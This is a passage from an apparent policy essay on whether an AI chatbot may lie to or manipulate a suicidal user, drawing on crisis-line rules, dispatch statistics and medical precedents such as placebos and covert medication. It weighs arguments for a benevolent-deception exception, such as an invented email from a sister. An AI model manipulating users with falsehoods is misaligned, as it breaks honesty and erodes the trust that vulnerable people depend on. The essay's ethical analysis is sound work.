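Bok similarly warns that when doctors prescribe placebos without telling their patients, the deception can spread from treatment and diagnosis to experiments. In *Sissela Bok*, an interview with Bill Moyers, she also agreed that bad examples are contagious. An AI company might go the same way, with its chatbot lying first to people who plan to die tonight, then to people who have thought about suicide this month, then to people who have started drinking again. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harm, but they warn that such a system could push users towards a narrow set of values and justify its nudges as benevolent. They would let users decide which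 goals a system helps them pursue.

But the slippery slope argument predicts that one exception will lead to others, and sometimes it doesn't. The law allows killing in self-defence without allowing killing whenever it seems useful. Korsgaard herself suggests replacing "very bad" with a test of principle. In John Rawls's theory of justice, for instance, inefficiency alone never justifies restricting liberty, though conditions that make liberty worthless might. A company could similarly allow lies only when the person would otherwise lose all power to choose, and this written limit would stay the same until somebody changed it. Letting the woman die because a manager might loosen the limit next year looks like rule worship. Defenders of the ban can answer that the danger is real because a company may profit from a looser limit, but the danger depends on who controls the limit and who can inspect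 it.

#### Public deceit defeats itself

Bok begins from a strong presumption against lying. Everyone depends on being able to believe most of what others say, and a liar enjoys this trust without helping to maintain it. To decide when a lie is justified anyway, Bok proposes a test of publicity, which Cox and Fritz set out in three steps:

- Look for truthful alternatives.
- Weigh the moral arguments for and against the lie.
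- Ask what a public jury of reasonable people would say about it.

Because would-be liars are poor judges, Bok wants them to consult real people where they can, including people with different outlooks. If there is no time, they have to imagine what those people would say. A version for counsellors, *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, keeps the same order and makes lying a last resort.

The test does not support a ban without exceptions by itself. A reasonable jury might well accept the invented email if every honest attempt had failed, and Bok told Moyers that lying may sometimes be necessary. Defenders of the ban need a further argument, about what happens when people learn of the policy:

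1. A lie helps only if the person believes it.
2. A company cannot hide a policy of lying to people in crisis from everyone who may one day be in crisis.
3. People who know of the policy will doubt what the system tells them in a crisis, even when it is true.
4. The policy therefore weakens both its own lies and the system's honest help.

The New York Review of Books gives the example of patients who know that doctors lie about diagnoses, and so will not believe a doctor who truthfully says that a tumour is benign. Similarly, if the woman asks the chatbot whether it has called the police and it has not, the truth could keep her talking, but only if she believes it.

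Critics can accept all this and still ask how much trust a company would lose by making an exception. Most people still trust friends who tell an occasional white lie, and someone in despair may not be thinking about a company's policies. If the exception saved lives and reduced trust only slightly, insisting on honesty for the sake of trust would be rule worship. The loss could be much larger for a system with millions of users than for one friend, but evidence is needed to establish its size.

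#### Who can see that the rule should give way?

The charge of rule worship holds only if somebody can plainly see that breaking the rule would do good. The reader of a story can see this when told that honesty has failed and that the lie will work, but the chatbot has to guess. Keeping the rule would be rule worship if good evidence had shown how to tell good exceptions from bad ones, but not while nobody can tell them apart. People can still amend a ban without exceptions when they have that evidence and the time to examine it. The ban only stops the chatbot from amending the rule in the middle of a conversation.

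### Cholbi's doubts about suicide prevention

In *From Paternalism to Suicide Prevention* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Michael Cholbi argues against what he calls the Paternalistic Presumption. Many people presume that others have enough reason, for the suicidal person's own sake, to use some measure to prevent the suicide, so that the burden of proof falls on those who would not use it. Cholbi sets aside his moral reservations about paternalism and grants that it could justify such measures in principle, but he doubts that they often meet three conditions in practice.

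Others must first have good grounds to expect a suicide attempt. Isolation, debt, chronic pain, drinking and depression all raise the risk, but they are common, and most people who have them never attempt suicide. Most suicidal people may have a mental illness, but only a tiny share of people with those illnesses die by suicide. Cholbi cites one prominent researcher's conclusion that even experts predict future suicidal thoughts about as well as a coin flip. This is a strong objection to a system that manipulates users because they fit a risk profile. The objection is weaker for the invented email because the woman has announced a plan and a time, though even that does not make the outcome certain.

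The measure must also work, and work better than one the person agrees to. Cholbi argues that most treatments have modest effects at best, and that people benefit more from help they cooperate with. People who accept help may differ from those who refuse it, so comparing voluntary with compelled treatment needs some care. The comparison also concerns hospital stays, drugs and therapy rather than a single lie told overnight. Still, defenders of the email need to show that it would do better than an honest conversation.

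Finally, the measure must make the person's life as a whole go better, not merely last longer. Cholbi points out that forced hospitalization can leave people traumatized, stigmatized, less employable and more isolated, and that some of these harms are linked to suicidal thoughts. One false email would probably do less damage than a forced stay in hospital. But it could make the woman distrust the next person who offers help, and make a real reconciliation with her sister harder.

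Cholbi concludes that many paternalistic measures fail at least one of these conditions, and that clinicians should prefer measures to which people consent. Because he does not conclude that all such measures fail, his argument does not establish a ban without exceptions, but it does remove the assumption that exceptions are justified by default.

### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

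Much of the dispute that remains turns on four questions of fact.

| Question | Answer that favours a ban without exceptions | Answer that favours an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Do crisis lines and clinicians rely on manipulation now? | They help people without it | They use it, and it prevents deaths |
| Does honest persuasion work as well? | It works about as well, or better | Some people respond only to manipulation |
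| Can someone else step in? | A human responder can usually reach the person in time | Often nobody can |
| Can one system's exception stay narrow? | It widens, or people stop believing the system | Outside reviewers can keep it rare |

The questions about honest persuasion and human responders matter most for estimating the benefit a ban gives up, because there is none if either works as well as the lie. Whether an exception can stay narrow affects how much harm the policy does to everyone else who uses the system, which the calculation for a single conversation leaves out. Present practice is useful mainly as evidence of whether deception is necessary. If crisis lines help people without tricking them, honest help is possible even in a severe crisis. Even if some clinicians do trick their patients, that doesn't show they had to.

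## Suicidal crises and what crisis lines permit

Crisis line counsellors talk to people in the woman's situation every night, so the lines' rules show what experienced helpers think such people need. The best-known American line is the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which people can call, text or message online. It replaced an older toll-free number in July 2022. Each contact goes to one of more than 200 independently run centres. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health runs the network with federal money and sets rules that every centre must follow.

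### The 988 policy, step by step

The main rules are in 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2022), which Vibrant last revised in June 2024. A new review was due in May 2026, but no newer edition seems to have appeared, and 988 Lifeline's *Research and Evaluation* page still listed the 2024 version in late November 2026. A companion document, 988 Lifeline's *Supplemental Guide* (2024), defines the terms. Together they require roughly this sequence:

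1. The counsellor asks everyone about suicide. Two questions are compulsory, though not word for word: whether the person has had thoughts of suicide in the past few days, and whether they have done anything to harm themselves today. The guide recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages.
2. If the person has had such thoughts, the counsellor carries out a safety assessment. It covers the desire to die, the intent, the capability, and "buffers", meaning whatever helps to keep the person alive.
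3. Throughout, the counsellor practises active engagement, which means deliberately building an alliance so that the person can help to secure their own safety. Ideally they write a safety plan together.
4. If the person is at imminent risk, the counsellor looks for the least invasive intervention that would keep them safe. A relative might stay with them, for example, or a mobile team of mental health workers might visit.
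5. If the person still cannot or will not act to stay safe, or if an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must ask for emergency services, with or without consent.
6. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and must review every dispatch afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

A person is at imminent risk if the counsellor judges that they are likely to seriously harm or kill themselves very soon unless somebody acts. A stated wish and intent to die, together with the capability, can be enough. The woman who plans to die before daylight would probably qualify. Other cases are less clear, and *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, an interview study of helpline staff, found no firm agreement about what "imminent" means.

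Counsellors still try to influence callers. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), which the current policy replaced, defined "active" engagement as intentional behaviour meant to improve the caller's mood, thoughts or actions. It warned against ordering callers about, but also against merely listening, which can leave them feeling stranded. It recommended inviting callers to talk about their reasons for dying, because people who feel heard tend to start giving reasons for living. Counsellors use this technique in the hope of a particular result, but it gives the caller no false belief and would probably still work if the counsellor explained it.

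The review after a dispatch resembles the safeguards usually applied to the use of force. The supervisor uses a form to check whether the counsellor tried to get consent, exhausted the other options and tried to include the person's wishes. The form also prompts staff to look for a psychiatric advance directive, a legal document in which someone states, while well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. The guide justifies the review by the need for accountability when "an individual's right to choose is taken away".

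### Whether counsellors may hide that help is coming

Neither the policy nor the guide has a rule on whether counsellors may deceive callers, for example by inventing facts, or on whether they must tell a person that they have sent emergency services without consent. The closest rules require counsellors to seek consent, and count an intervention as voluntary only if the person agreed to it without coercion. A counsellor who asked for consent, was refused, and then had a colleague phone 911 without telling the person would not have broken a rule in either document.

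Older standards were more explicit. The 2010 policy quotes an accreditation standard of the American Association of Suicidology that allowed intervention "without the client's consent or knowledge" when consent was impossible. About two thirds of the network's centres then held that accreditation. The current division of labour also makes it easy to conceal a call to 911. The National Emergency Number Association, which writes standards for American 911 centres, recommends that a second staff member contact 911 while the counsellor keeps talking to the person at risk. Under the same standard, NENA (2025), the crisis centre should tell 911 whether the person agrees.

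Crisis centres seem to differ on whether they tell people when they send first responders. Fichter (2024), in *Study Report*, surveyed 47 counsellors who had worked at 20 American suicide prevention centres. Counsellors at three 988 centres said their organisation does not always do so, while those at seven others said it does in all or many cases. At two centres, colleagues gave opposite answers. The counsellors volunteered through social media and direct messages, so the survey doesn't show how common each practice is.

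One of these counsellors had just taken a new Vibrant course, which taught counsellors to generally tell callers that 911 was on its way, so that callers could prepare for the police. The exception was a caller who might die before help arrived if told. If this account is right, the network teaches disclosure as the default, although its written policy does not require it.

Concealment can also go wrong. Another counsellor, whose centre forbade disclosure, described a caller who died by suicide when the responders arrived, and blamed the secrecy for the death. *Collaboration and consent in decisions to initiate emergency dispatches for suicide risk*, a study of the Veterans Crisis Line, found that veterans who had called for emotional support were surprised to receive a risk assessment and a dispatch. It recommended revising the guidelines on disclosure.

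Leaving something unsaid may not be manipulation in itself. But a counsellor who keeps a man talking by letting him believe that nobody is coming is relying on a false belief to influence him, and that fits the definition. Defenders of an exception can therefore fairly claim that some crisis centres already make one. It is much narrower than an exception that would allow the invented email, though. The counsellor hides a single fact for a matter of minutes, the man learns the truth when the responders arrive, and a supervisor reviews what happened. The counsellor also doesn't use the false belief to give him a reason to live.

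Much of the concealment may also be avoidable. One counsellor in Fichter's survey wanted 988 to tell callers that if they cannot agree on a safety plan, somebody will make one for them. A chatbot that could alert responders could give users a similar warning before they said anything alarming. Some people would then say less, but those who continued would know that the chatbot might alert responders.

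### How often 988 sends help without consent

*What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), a paper for Vibrant, compiles the network's dispatch figures up to September 2023. The figures come from centres that agreed to report on imminent risk, and from the national backup centres that take overflow calls. The table gives each outcome as a share of all calls answered.

| | Other reporting centres | National backup centres |
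|---|---|---|
| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Emergency services sent | 38,759 (2.0%) | 19,457 (1.7%) |
| Sent with the person's agreement | 16,779 (0.9%) | 10,125 (0.9%) |
| Sent without agreement | 16,402 (0.8%) | 7,281 (0.6%) |
| Person not found, agreement unknown | 5,578 (0.3%) | 2,051 (0.2%) |

Fewer than one call in a hundred ended in a recorded involuntary dispatch. Even if every person responders failed to find had refused help, the share would be only about 1.1% at the first group of centres and 0.8% at the second. These figures are rough because centres recorded calls differently, some sent duplicate reports, and many stopped reporting early.

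Those percentages also include many callers who were in no danger of suicide. Among calls at imminent risk, counsellors sent help without the caller's agreement in about 25% of cases at the first group of centres and 19% at the backup centres, though centres recorded risk and dispatch separately, so the two may not match exactly. In an earlier study by Gould and colleagues, which Drapeau summarizes, counsellors filled in a form for each of 491 imminent-risk calls at eight centres in 2012. They sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of these calls and with it in 19.1%. Counsellors could therefore realistically send emergency services to someone like the woman without her agreement.

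The likelihood of a dispatch depends partly on who answers. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to one ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The Veterans Crisis Line sends help on roughly 5% to 6% of calls, according to an official quoted in Government Executive (2024). In Georgia, callers at imminent risk were five times more likely to get a visit from law enforcement in areas without mobile crisis teams.

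Habit can strongly affect how often crisis counsellors call the police. A centre in Houston replaced the term "active rescue" with "sending law enforcement" and backed the change with training and supervision. Its calls to law enforcement fell by 65% in less than a year, according to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline's *Standards, Training and Practices Committee Conference Call Meeting Minutes* (2020). The minutes don't record what happened to the callers, so they don't show whether calling the police less often was safe.

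### Lines that accept a refusal

In a 2024 statement on police involvement in the 988 Lifeline, Vibrant explained why it overrides refusals. People who contact a suicide prevention service usually still have mixed feelings about dying. Suicidal distress narrows their thinking until they cannot see other ways to reduce the pain, and psychosis or intoxication can impair their judgment further. This reasoning is close to Cholbi's argument that outsiders may interfere when something has distorted a person's reasoning. The 2010 policy also included the reason that suicide devastates relatives and friends. That reason isn't paternalistic, so it would also cover the suicidal nihilist, whom Cholbi's argument leaves out.

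Samaritans, the helpline charity in Britain and Ireland, gives more weight to self-determination. Its volunteers traditionally accept that callers may make their own decisions, including the decision to die. A competent adult can normally refuse help, but volunteers can send it if a caller asks for it or can no longer decide, and they treat children differently. Two American centres that use the Samaritans name had also resisted intervening without callers' knowledge, but they later adopted the practice, according to Mad in America, a website critical of mainstream psychiatry.

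Trans Lifeline, a peer support line for transgender people, never intervenes without the caller's consent. Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* argues that a forced intervention can add to what makes its callers suicidal, such as transphobic treatment by people in power. It also argues that peer support is impossible without trust, which also matters to callers who are in no immediate danger. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem with 988* (2024) accuses the larger 988 network of violating consent and compromising safety.

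Fear of the police is common. Drapeau reports an April 2023 Pew and Ipsos poll of 5,052 American adults in which 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement, 40% that they would have to go to hospital, and 23% that they might end up in jail. In a smaller survey on Mad in America, 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling a hotline. Good Morning America reported on Rae Powell, a Black woman who called the old Lifeline in 2021 with a plan to kill herself. Powell says that she told the operator she was afraid of the police, and that officers came anyway with their hands on their holsters.

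Vibrant concedes much of this, including that police encounters can injure or kill people, that an involuntary intervention can cause trauma and shame, that hospital bills can deepen a crisis, and that these harms can deter people from seeking help again. Under the 2010 policy, counsellors were supposed to disregard the possible effects of involuntary hospitalization when deciding whether to send help. Since 2024, centres have had to teach counsellors about these dangers.

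The evidence doesn't settle who is right. Polls measure worry but don't count the people who decide not to call. On the other side, the 2010 policy cites mixed research. Some people found involuntary hospitalization punitive, while most patients in other studies described their stay positively a year later. Comparing death rates among callers to the different lines would not help much either, because different people call each line.

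The two sides are arguing mainly about force, which matters for a ban on manipulation, but some of the anger is about secrecy. Another article on Mad in America describes callers who felt betrayed and more isolated after learning that a line advertised as confidential had covertly traced them. People might well react the same way to a chatbot that had lied to keep them alive.

### How well honest help works

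When Gould and colleagues followed up suicidal callers to eight centres in 2003 and 2004, nearly 12% said, without being asked, that the call had stopped them from killing or harming themselves. Only two of these 44 people had received emergency services. In the 2012 study, counsellors judged that 192 of the 491 callers at imminent risk, or 39%, had become safe enough during the call to need no rescue. The counsellors were assessing their own calls, and callers may be wrong about what stopped them. Still, conversation alone seems to help some people who are very close to suicide.

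Talking often fails once a suicide attempt is in progress. In the 2012 study, counsellors persuaded 30.3% of callers in this situation to accept emergency services, and for another 10.1% the risk fell enough that they weren't needed. In 47.5% of cases, the counsellors sent help without the caller's cooperation.

How counsellors handle the conversation also matters. Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier American network and found that empathy, respect and, to a lesser degree, solving problems together went with better results. But in 15.6% of calls, the counsellor was rated unacceptable on at least one measure of support or rapport. In 10 of 33 calls where a suicide attempt was in progress, the counsellor neither tried to get the caller to stop nor discussed the need for rescue. So when an honest conversation fails to help a caller, the reason may be that the counsellor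 handled it badly.

Results over a longer period are harder to interpret. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study of 646 calls to the Veterans Crisis Line in which 84% ended with the problem resolved or a referral, but rates the study at high risk of bias. In China, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed 1,656 young people for up to a year after a hotline call, and 278 of them (16.8%) went on to a suicidal act. One call clearly does not end the danger, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many would have gone on to a suicidal act if they had not called.

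*Young adult suicide rate down 11% over 2.5 years* (Shastri, 2026) reports a *JAMA* study which found that suicides among Americans aged 15 to 23 were 11% below projections between July 2022, when the 988 crisis line opened, and December 2024. That is nearly 4,400 fewer deaths than projected. The American Foundation for Suicide Prevention's page *988 suicide and crisis lifeline* credits the line with the reduction. That may be right, but the gap could have other causes, and it doesn't show how much the line's conversations and emergency dispatches each contributed.

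#### Safety plans and no-suicide contracts

A safety plan gives the person something to use after the conversation ends. It lists warning signs, ways to cope, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and steps to make the surroundings safer. Barbara Stanley and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. Five departments offered a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, and four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.0% of patients at the departments offering the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% at those giving usual care. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the departments may have differed in other ways, and the phone calls may explain part of the difference in results.

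Clinicians used to rely more on no-suicide contracts, in which a patient promises not to attempt suicide. Craig Bryan and colleagues (2017) compared these contracts with crisis response plans, which are similar to safety plans, in a randomized trial of 97 American soldiers. Over six months, an estimated 19% of the contract group attempted suicide, compared with 5% of those with a plan. Only eight people attempted suicide in all, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But the result is plausible, because a contract relies on the person's sense of obligation and gives them nothing to do when the urge returns.

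*Interventions for suicide and self-injury* (Fox et al., 2020) combined 1,125 randomized trials from about fifty years. The treatments had small effects on average, no type was consistently better than the others, and results had not improved over the decades. Defenders of an exception can argue that if the best honest help achieves little, a lie has more room to do better. But the finding should also make them doubt that one invented message would do more than a whole course of treatment. None of this research compared a lie with an honest conversation, so it gives no estimate of the difference between *p*ₘ and *p*ₐ.

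### A worked example: "Nobody would miss me"

Suppose a man tells a crisis line that he is thinking of killing himself and that nobody would miss him. He has mentioned a brother. A helper willing to lie could say that the brother has just contacted the line, frantic with worry.

The 2010 policy contains an honest version of this message. If a friend really has called the line about someone, the counsellor can tell that person that "Billy called us because he cares about you". The policy encourages counsellors to resist callers' requests for anonymity partly because such a message is so valuable.

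If there were no Billy, a trained counsellor would probably not begin by arguing. NENA (2022) advises 911 staff that trying to convince callers to live before hearing their reasons for dying can make things worse. The counsellor also doesn't know whether "Of course people would miss you" is true. A better reply would be, "That sounds very lonely. What happened today that made it feel like this?" The counsellor would also ask directly whether he has done anything to harm himself.

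Once the caller has talked for a while, the counsellor can ask who helped him through earlier bad times and whether anybody is nearby now. If he brings up his brother again, the counsellor might ask when they last spoke and whether he would phone his brother with the counsellor on the line. If he refuses, they can plan the next few hours without the brother, and the counsellor can offer to call back tomorrow.

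According to the 2010 policy, the belief that nobody would care is more often a product of depression than an accurate description, so careful questions may reveal someone who would miss him. But some people really are alone. The counsellor can then honestly tell him only that this could change, and help him find company and support. The lie seems most useful in such a case, but a phone call to the brother is also most likely to expose it then.

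| | Invented message from the brother | The counsellor's honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| If it works | He waits for a brother who knows nothing about it | He has a plan for tonight and perhaps real contact with his brother |
| If it fails | He asks to speak to his brother, and the helper has to lie again or confess | He is still in danger, but the counsellor can try something else or send help |
| If he learns the truth | He concludes that someone had to invent a person who cared | He has no lie to discover, unless the counsellor has hidden a dispatch |

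The man could learn the truth within minutes, while he is still in danger. The helper also knows almost nothing about the brother, who might be estranged, dead, or the cause of the crisis. An honest reply may not be enough, and the man may die when a lie might have kept him alive for another hour. That hour would matter most if responders were already on their way. But counsellors in that position try to keep the person talking until help arrives, and they can do this without inventing a message from the brother.

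## When clinicians may deceive or steer patients

People who want an exception to a ban on manipulation by AI point out that doctors, nurses and carers sometimes hide things from patients or steer them, apparently for the patients' own good. If good care depends on manipulation, a ban would hold AI systems to a stricter standard than medicine sets for itself. Professional bodies have examined most of these practices and now allow much less than many people assume.

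### Withholding information

Doctors used to claim a "therapeutic privilege" to withhold information that might distress patients or slow their recovery. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, rejected the privilege in June 2006 (O'Reilly, 2006, *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*). Under its current guidance, the AMA considers it unacceptable to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot make an informed decision. The doctor must then tell the patient once the emergency is over. Doctors may also start urgent treatment without consent, but must inform the patient or a representative as soon as they can (American Medical Association, 2024).

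Doctors may still break bad news gradually. The AMA advises them to ask patients in advance how much they want to know, and to respect a genuine wish not to know. A doctor considering a delay should consult relatives, colleagues or an ethics committee, and follow a definite plan so that the delay does not become permanent.

British law gives doctors a little more room to withhold information. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this because she believed that women who knew would ask for a caesarean, and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered severe injuries. The court held that the obstetrician should have disclosed the risk. It kept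 a "therapeutic exception" for cases where a doctor reasonably believes that disclosing a risk would seriously harm the patient's health. But the court ruled that doctors may not use the exception to stop patients from making choices the doctors think are bad for them.

The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, narrows the exception further in *Decision making and consent*. Serious harm must mean more than the chance that the patient will become upset, refuse treatment or choose an alternative, and a doctor who is considering withholding information should take legal advice. Doctors must also answer patients' questions honestly.

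This exception can apply even when the patient has capacity, meaning the ability to make the decision in question. It might cover a psychiatrist who keeps a frightening test result from a suicidal patient with capacity for a few days. It gives much less support to the invented email, because the chatbot makes up a fact rather than withholding one, and does so to change the woman's decision. The obstetrician lost her case after staying silent for the same purpose.

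### Placebos with and without deceit

A placebo is a treatment that the doctor believes has no specific effect on the patient's condition, such as a sugar pill. A doctor who passes one off as a real drug is manipulating the patient by relying on a false belief. According to *Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale*, some health researchers defend the practice when no other treatment is available or the deception seems trivial. Most ethicists reject it, partly because patients who find out may lose trust in their doctors and stop seeking care.

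In 2006, the AMA's ethics council proposed a ban on secret placebos. Delegates heard testimony that patients' knowledge of the placebo "would nullify the placebo effect", according to Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical*. They sent the council's report back, but adopted a version of it that November. The philosopher Anne Barnhill later challenged the policy in the *Hastings Center Report*, as American Medical News (2012) reported.

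The American Medical Association's current policy is a compromise. The doctor must explain that comparing several medications, including a placebo, may help them both understand the condition, and the patient must agree in general terms. The doctor does not have to reveal when the patient is taking the placebo. Advance consent works here, though it would probably fail for a false email, because the patient can know about the arrangement without knowing which pill is the placebo.

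Researchers have since tested whether placebos need concealment. Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, openly gave placebo pills to patients with irritable bowel syndrome for three weeks. These patients improved more than others who had the same contact with staff but no pills. *Patients’ experiences treated with open-label placebo versus double-blind placebo* (Haas, Ongaro and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's later six-week trial with 308 patients. Open placebos did better than usual treatment alone, and did not differ significantly from placebos given "double-blind", when neither patients nor staff knew who was getting what.

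Nobody had lied to the double-blind patients, though, since they knew that their pills contained either a placebo or peppermint oil. *If only they knew!* (2024) compared an open placebo directly with a deceptive one in 60 healthy volunteers at a French university clinic, and found that the open placebo was not inferior at reducing pain.

The largest review, *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025), combined 60 randomized trials totaling 4,648 participants. The table gives the average benefit of open placebos over the control groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as moderate.

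| Trials or outcomes | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 0.35 | 0.26 to 0.44 |
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.57 |
| Generally healthy people | 0.29 | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| What participants reported | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
| What researchers measured objectively | 0.09 | −0.12 to 0.29 |

People who take open placebos tend to report feeling better, but the trials have not shown any other change. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers, and only two of the 60 trials had a low risk of bias. Deceptive placebos may do slightly more. Fendel and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which such placebos had a small but statistically significant effect on outcomes recorded by observers.

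Open placebos may also depend on how staff promote them. In most trials, staff told participants that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body responds to it automatically. The average benefit was 0.38 in trials with this encouragement and 0.11 in trials without it, although the difference could be due to chance. A doctor who calls a small effect "powerful" is exaggerating, so an open placebo that needs the exaggeration isn't entirely honest.

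Even so, the delegates' witnesses were too confident. For symptoms such as pain and fatigue, patients can get much of the benefit of a placebo even when they know it is one. In 2006 hardly anyone had tried giving placebos openly, so a defender of deceptive placebos would have compared them with no treatment and overestimated what patients would lose without the deception. No trial of open placebos has measured a decision to stay alive, so this does not show that honesty works equally well for someone near suicide.

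### Comforting untruths in dementia care

Suppose a woman with advanced dementia asks every afternoon when her husband, who died ten years ago, is coming to collect her. If a carer tells her he is dead, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, forget it, and ask again the next day. Many carers would say he is on his way. In a British survey that Ian James and colleagues published in 2006, nearly all the care staff who responded admitted to telling residents such lies.

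No major code gives carers general permission to lie to people with dementia. A 2016 inquiry into truth and lying in dementia care by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, recommended starting as close to the truth as possible and moving towards distraction or untruth only if honesty causes too much distress. Carers can often respond honestly to the feeling behind a question, for example by saying "You're missing him. What was he like when you met?" This resembles validation therapy, which accepts the person's emotions without correcting their facts. A Cochrane review found too few good trials to tell whether validation therapy works, and the evidence on comforting lies is no better.

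The case for the lie is still fairly strong when the honest reply fails. The woman has no decision to make that depends on the truth, and she cannot remember it long enough to come to terms with her loss. But the woman writing to the chatbot at two in the morning will still remember the email at noon, and the lie concerns the most important decision she could make.

### Covert medication

Carers sometimes crush a tablet into a resident's food without telling the resident. In England, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and social care, considers this likely to be appropriate only when:

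- The person actively refuses the medicine.
- An assessment shows that the person does not have the capacity to understand the consequences of refusing.
- The medicine is essential to the person's health and wellbeing.
- Staff have looked into why the person refuses and have tried every less restrictive option.

*When care home staff give medicines without a resident knowing*, from NICE, the body that issues national guidance on care, rules out covert medication for anyone who has capacity to decide about their own treatment. Such a person may refuse a medicine even if staff and relatives think the refusal foolish. When a resident lacks capacity, staff must decide separately about each medicine, conceal it for as short a time as possible, and review its concealment regularly. Under NICE's *Quality statement 6*, they must first hold a meeting with the prescriber, a pharmacist and somebody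 who can speak for the resident, and produce a written plan. In an urgent case a shorter discussion is enough, but a formal meeting must follow as soon as possible. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Medicines in health and adult social care*, providers who gave medicines covertly did not always comply with the law on capacity.

The Court of Appeal's May 2024 judgment in *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* shows how much covert medication can achieve and how hard it can be to stop. A, a young woman with a mild learning disability, autism and epilepsy, had not gone through puberty by 18 because of an ovarian condition. Hormone tablets would have treated it, but she refused them, and her mother did not encourage her to take them. In 2019 a judge moved her to a care home. She was still refusing fifteen months after the court declared the treatment to be in her interests. In September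 2020 the judge authorized covert medication at a hearing from which the court excluded her mother. Every day, staff offered A the tablets, she refused, and they crushed them into her food.

By 2022 the treatment had taken A through puberty, which will benefit her permanently. But she still needed tablets to protect her bones and heart, and nobody had planned how to end the deception. A new judge was surprised that A had not found out, and told her mother about the covert medication in September 2022. Professionals then spent more than a year trying to persuade A to take the tablets openly. In 2024, against the advice of the whole care team, the judge ordered that the covert medication stop, that A be told what had happened, and that she go home. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision. It accepted the judge's view that the secret could easily come out and that telling A the truth offered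 the best chance of persuading her to take the tablets by choice.

Martin (2024), who observed several of the hearings, describes the plan for telling her about the covert medication. Staff would explain it over a few days, with a letter from the judge, and assure her that it had stopped. The hospital trust's lawyer asked for the letter to encourage A to trust her doctors. Martin found the request curious, since A was about to learn that staff had medicated her despite her daily refusals. A had already told her solicitor, "I will never believe or trust any of you." She did not yet know about the tablets, so the deception cannot have caused that distrust, but it gave her a good reason for it.

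Defenders of an exception can cite this case as real evidence that deceit sometimes achieves what persuasion cannot, but the success of covert medication is poor evidence that the invented email would succeed. A hormone works whatever the patient believes, so staff had to keep A from noticing the tablets but did not have to change her mind, whereas the email can work only by changing the woman's mind.

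### Paradoxical instructions

Some therapists tell patients to do the thing that troubles them, a technique the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl called paradoxical intention. A man with insomnia, for example, might lie in bed and try to stay awake. Trying to fall asleep has been keeping him up, so he may fall asleep once he stops trying. The therapist can explain all of this beforehand, so the technique need not involve manipulation.

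A more devious version relies on defiance. A therapist tells a couple to keep quarrelling, or warns a patient not to recover too quickly, hoping they will rebel. This works only if they misunderstand what the therapist wants, so it does fit the definition of manipulation. In 1987, Varda Shoham-Salomon and Robert Rosenthal combined the results of studies of paradoxical techniques and found them about as effective on average as ordinary treatment, which does not suggest that therapists need the trick. Writers on the technique also usually advise against using it with suicidal patients, because they might follow the instruction.

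The main psychological associations have no specific rule on deception in therapy. The American Psychological Association's 2017 ethics code requires therapists to obtain informed consent and to explain the nature and likely course of treatment as early as they can. A separate statement of ideals allows that deception may sometimes be justifiable if it maximizes benefit and minimizes harm. Psychologists must then consider whether they need it, what may follow, and how to repair any mistrust. The association's detailed rules on deception cover research, where psychologists may use it only if no honest alternative is feasible and must explain it afterwards. The British Psychological Society's 2021 code lists honesty, openness and candour as part of integrity, and makes no exception for therapy. A therapist could therefore cite the American ideals to defend a benevolent lie, but they contain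 very little about when such a lie is acceptable.

### Nudges and the displeased doctor

Doctors can nudge patients with forms that come with one box already ticked. Scott Halpern and colleagues studied such defaults in 2013 with seriously ill patients who were filling in instructions for their future care. When the form preselected comfort-oriented care, 77% of patients chose it, compared with 61% when the form had no default and 43% when it preselected life-prolonging care. The researchers then told the patients what they had done and let them change their answers, but few did. The patients may have had no firm preference, or defaults may keep influencing people even after they know about them.

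The General Medical Council requires doctors to try to present options objectively and to be aware of how their own preferences might affect their language. It allows them to recommend a treatment if they give their reasons and the alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely agree that manipulation undermines consent, but they disagree about which nudges are manipulative. Some also argue that a manipulative nudge can be justified. Doctors can avoid most of this problem by telling patients when an option is the default.

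Authority is harder to neutralize. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, a patient takes a drug because of the doctor's displeasure, though the doctor tells no lies and makes no threats. An ordinary consultation could easily drift into this. "I recommend it, because your blood pressure is dangerously high" gives the patient a reason. "I'd worry about you if you didn't take it" also gives one, if the doctor really would worry and the danger justifies it. But if the doctor sighs, looks at the clock and says, "Well, I can't help people who won't help themselves", the patient learns only that refusing the drug may lose them the goodwill of someone they depend on.

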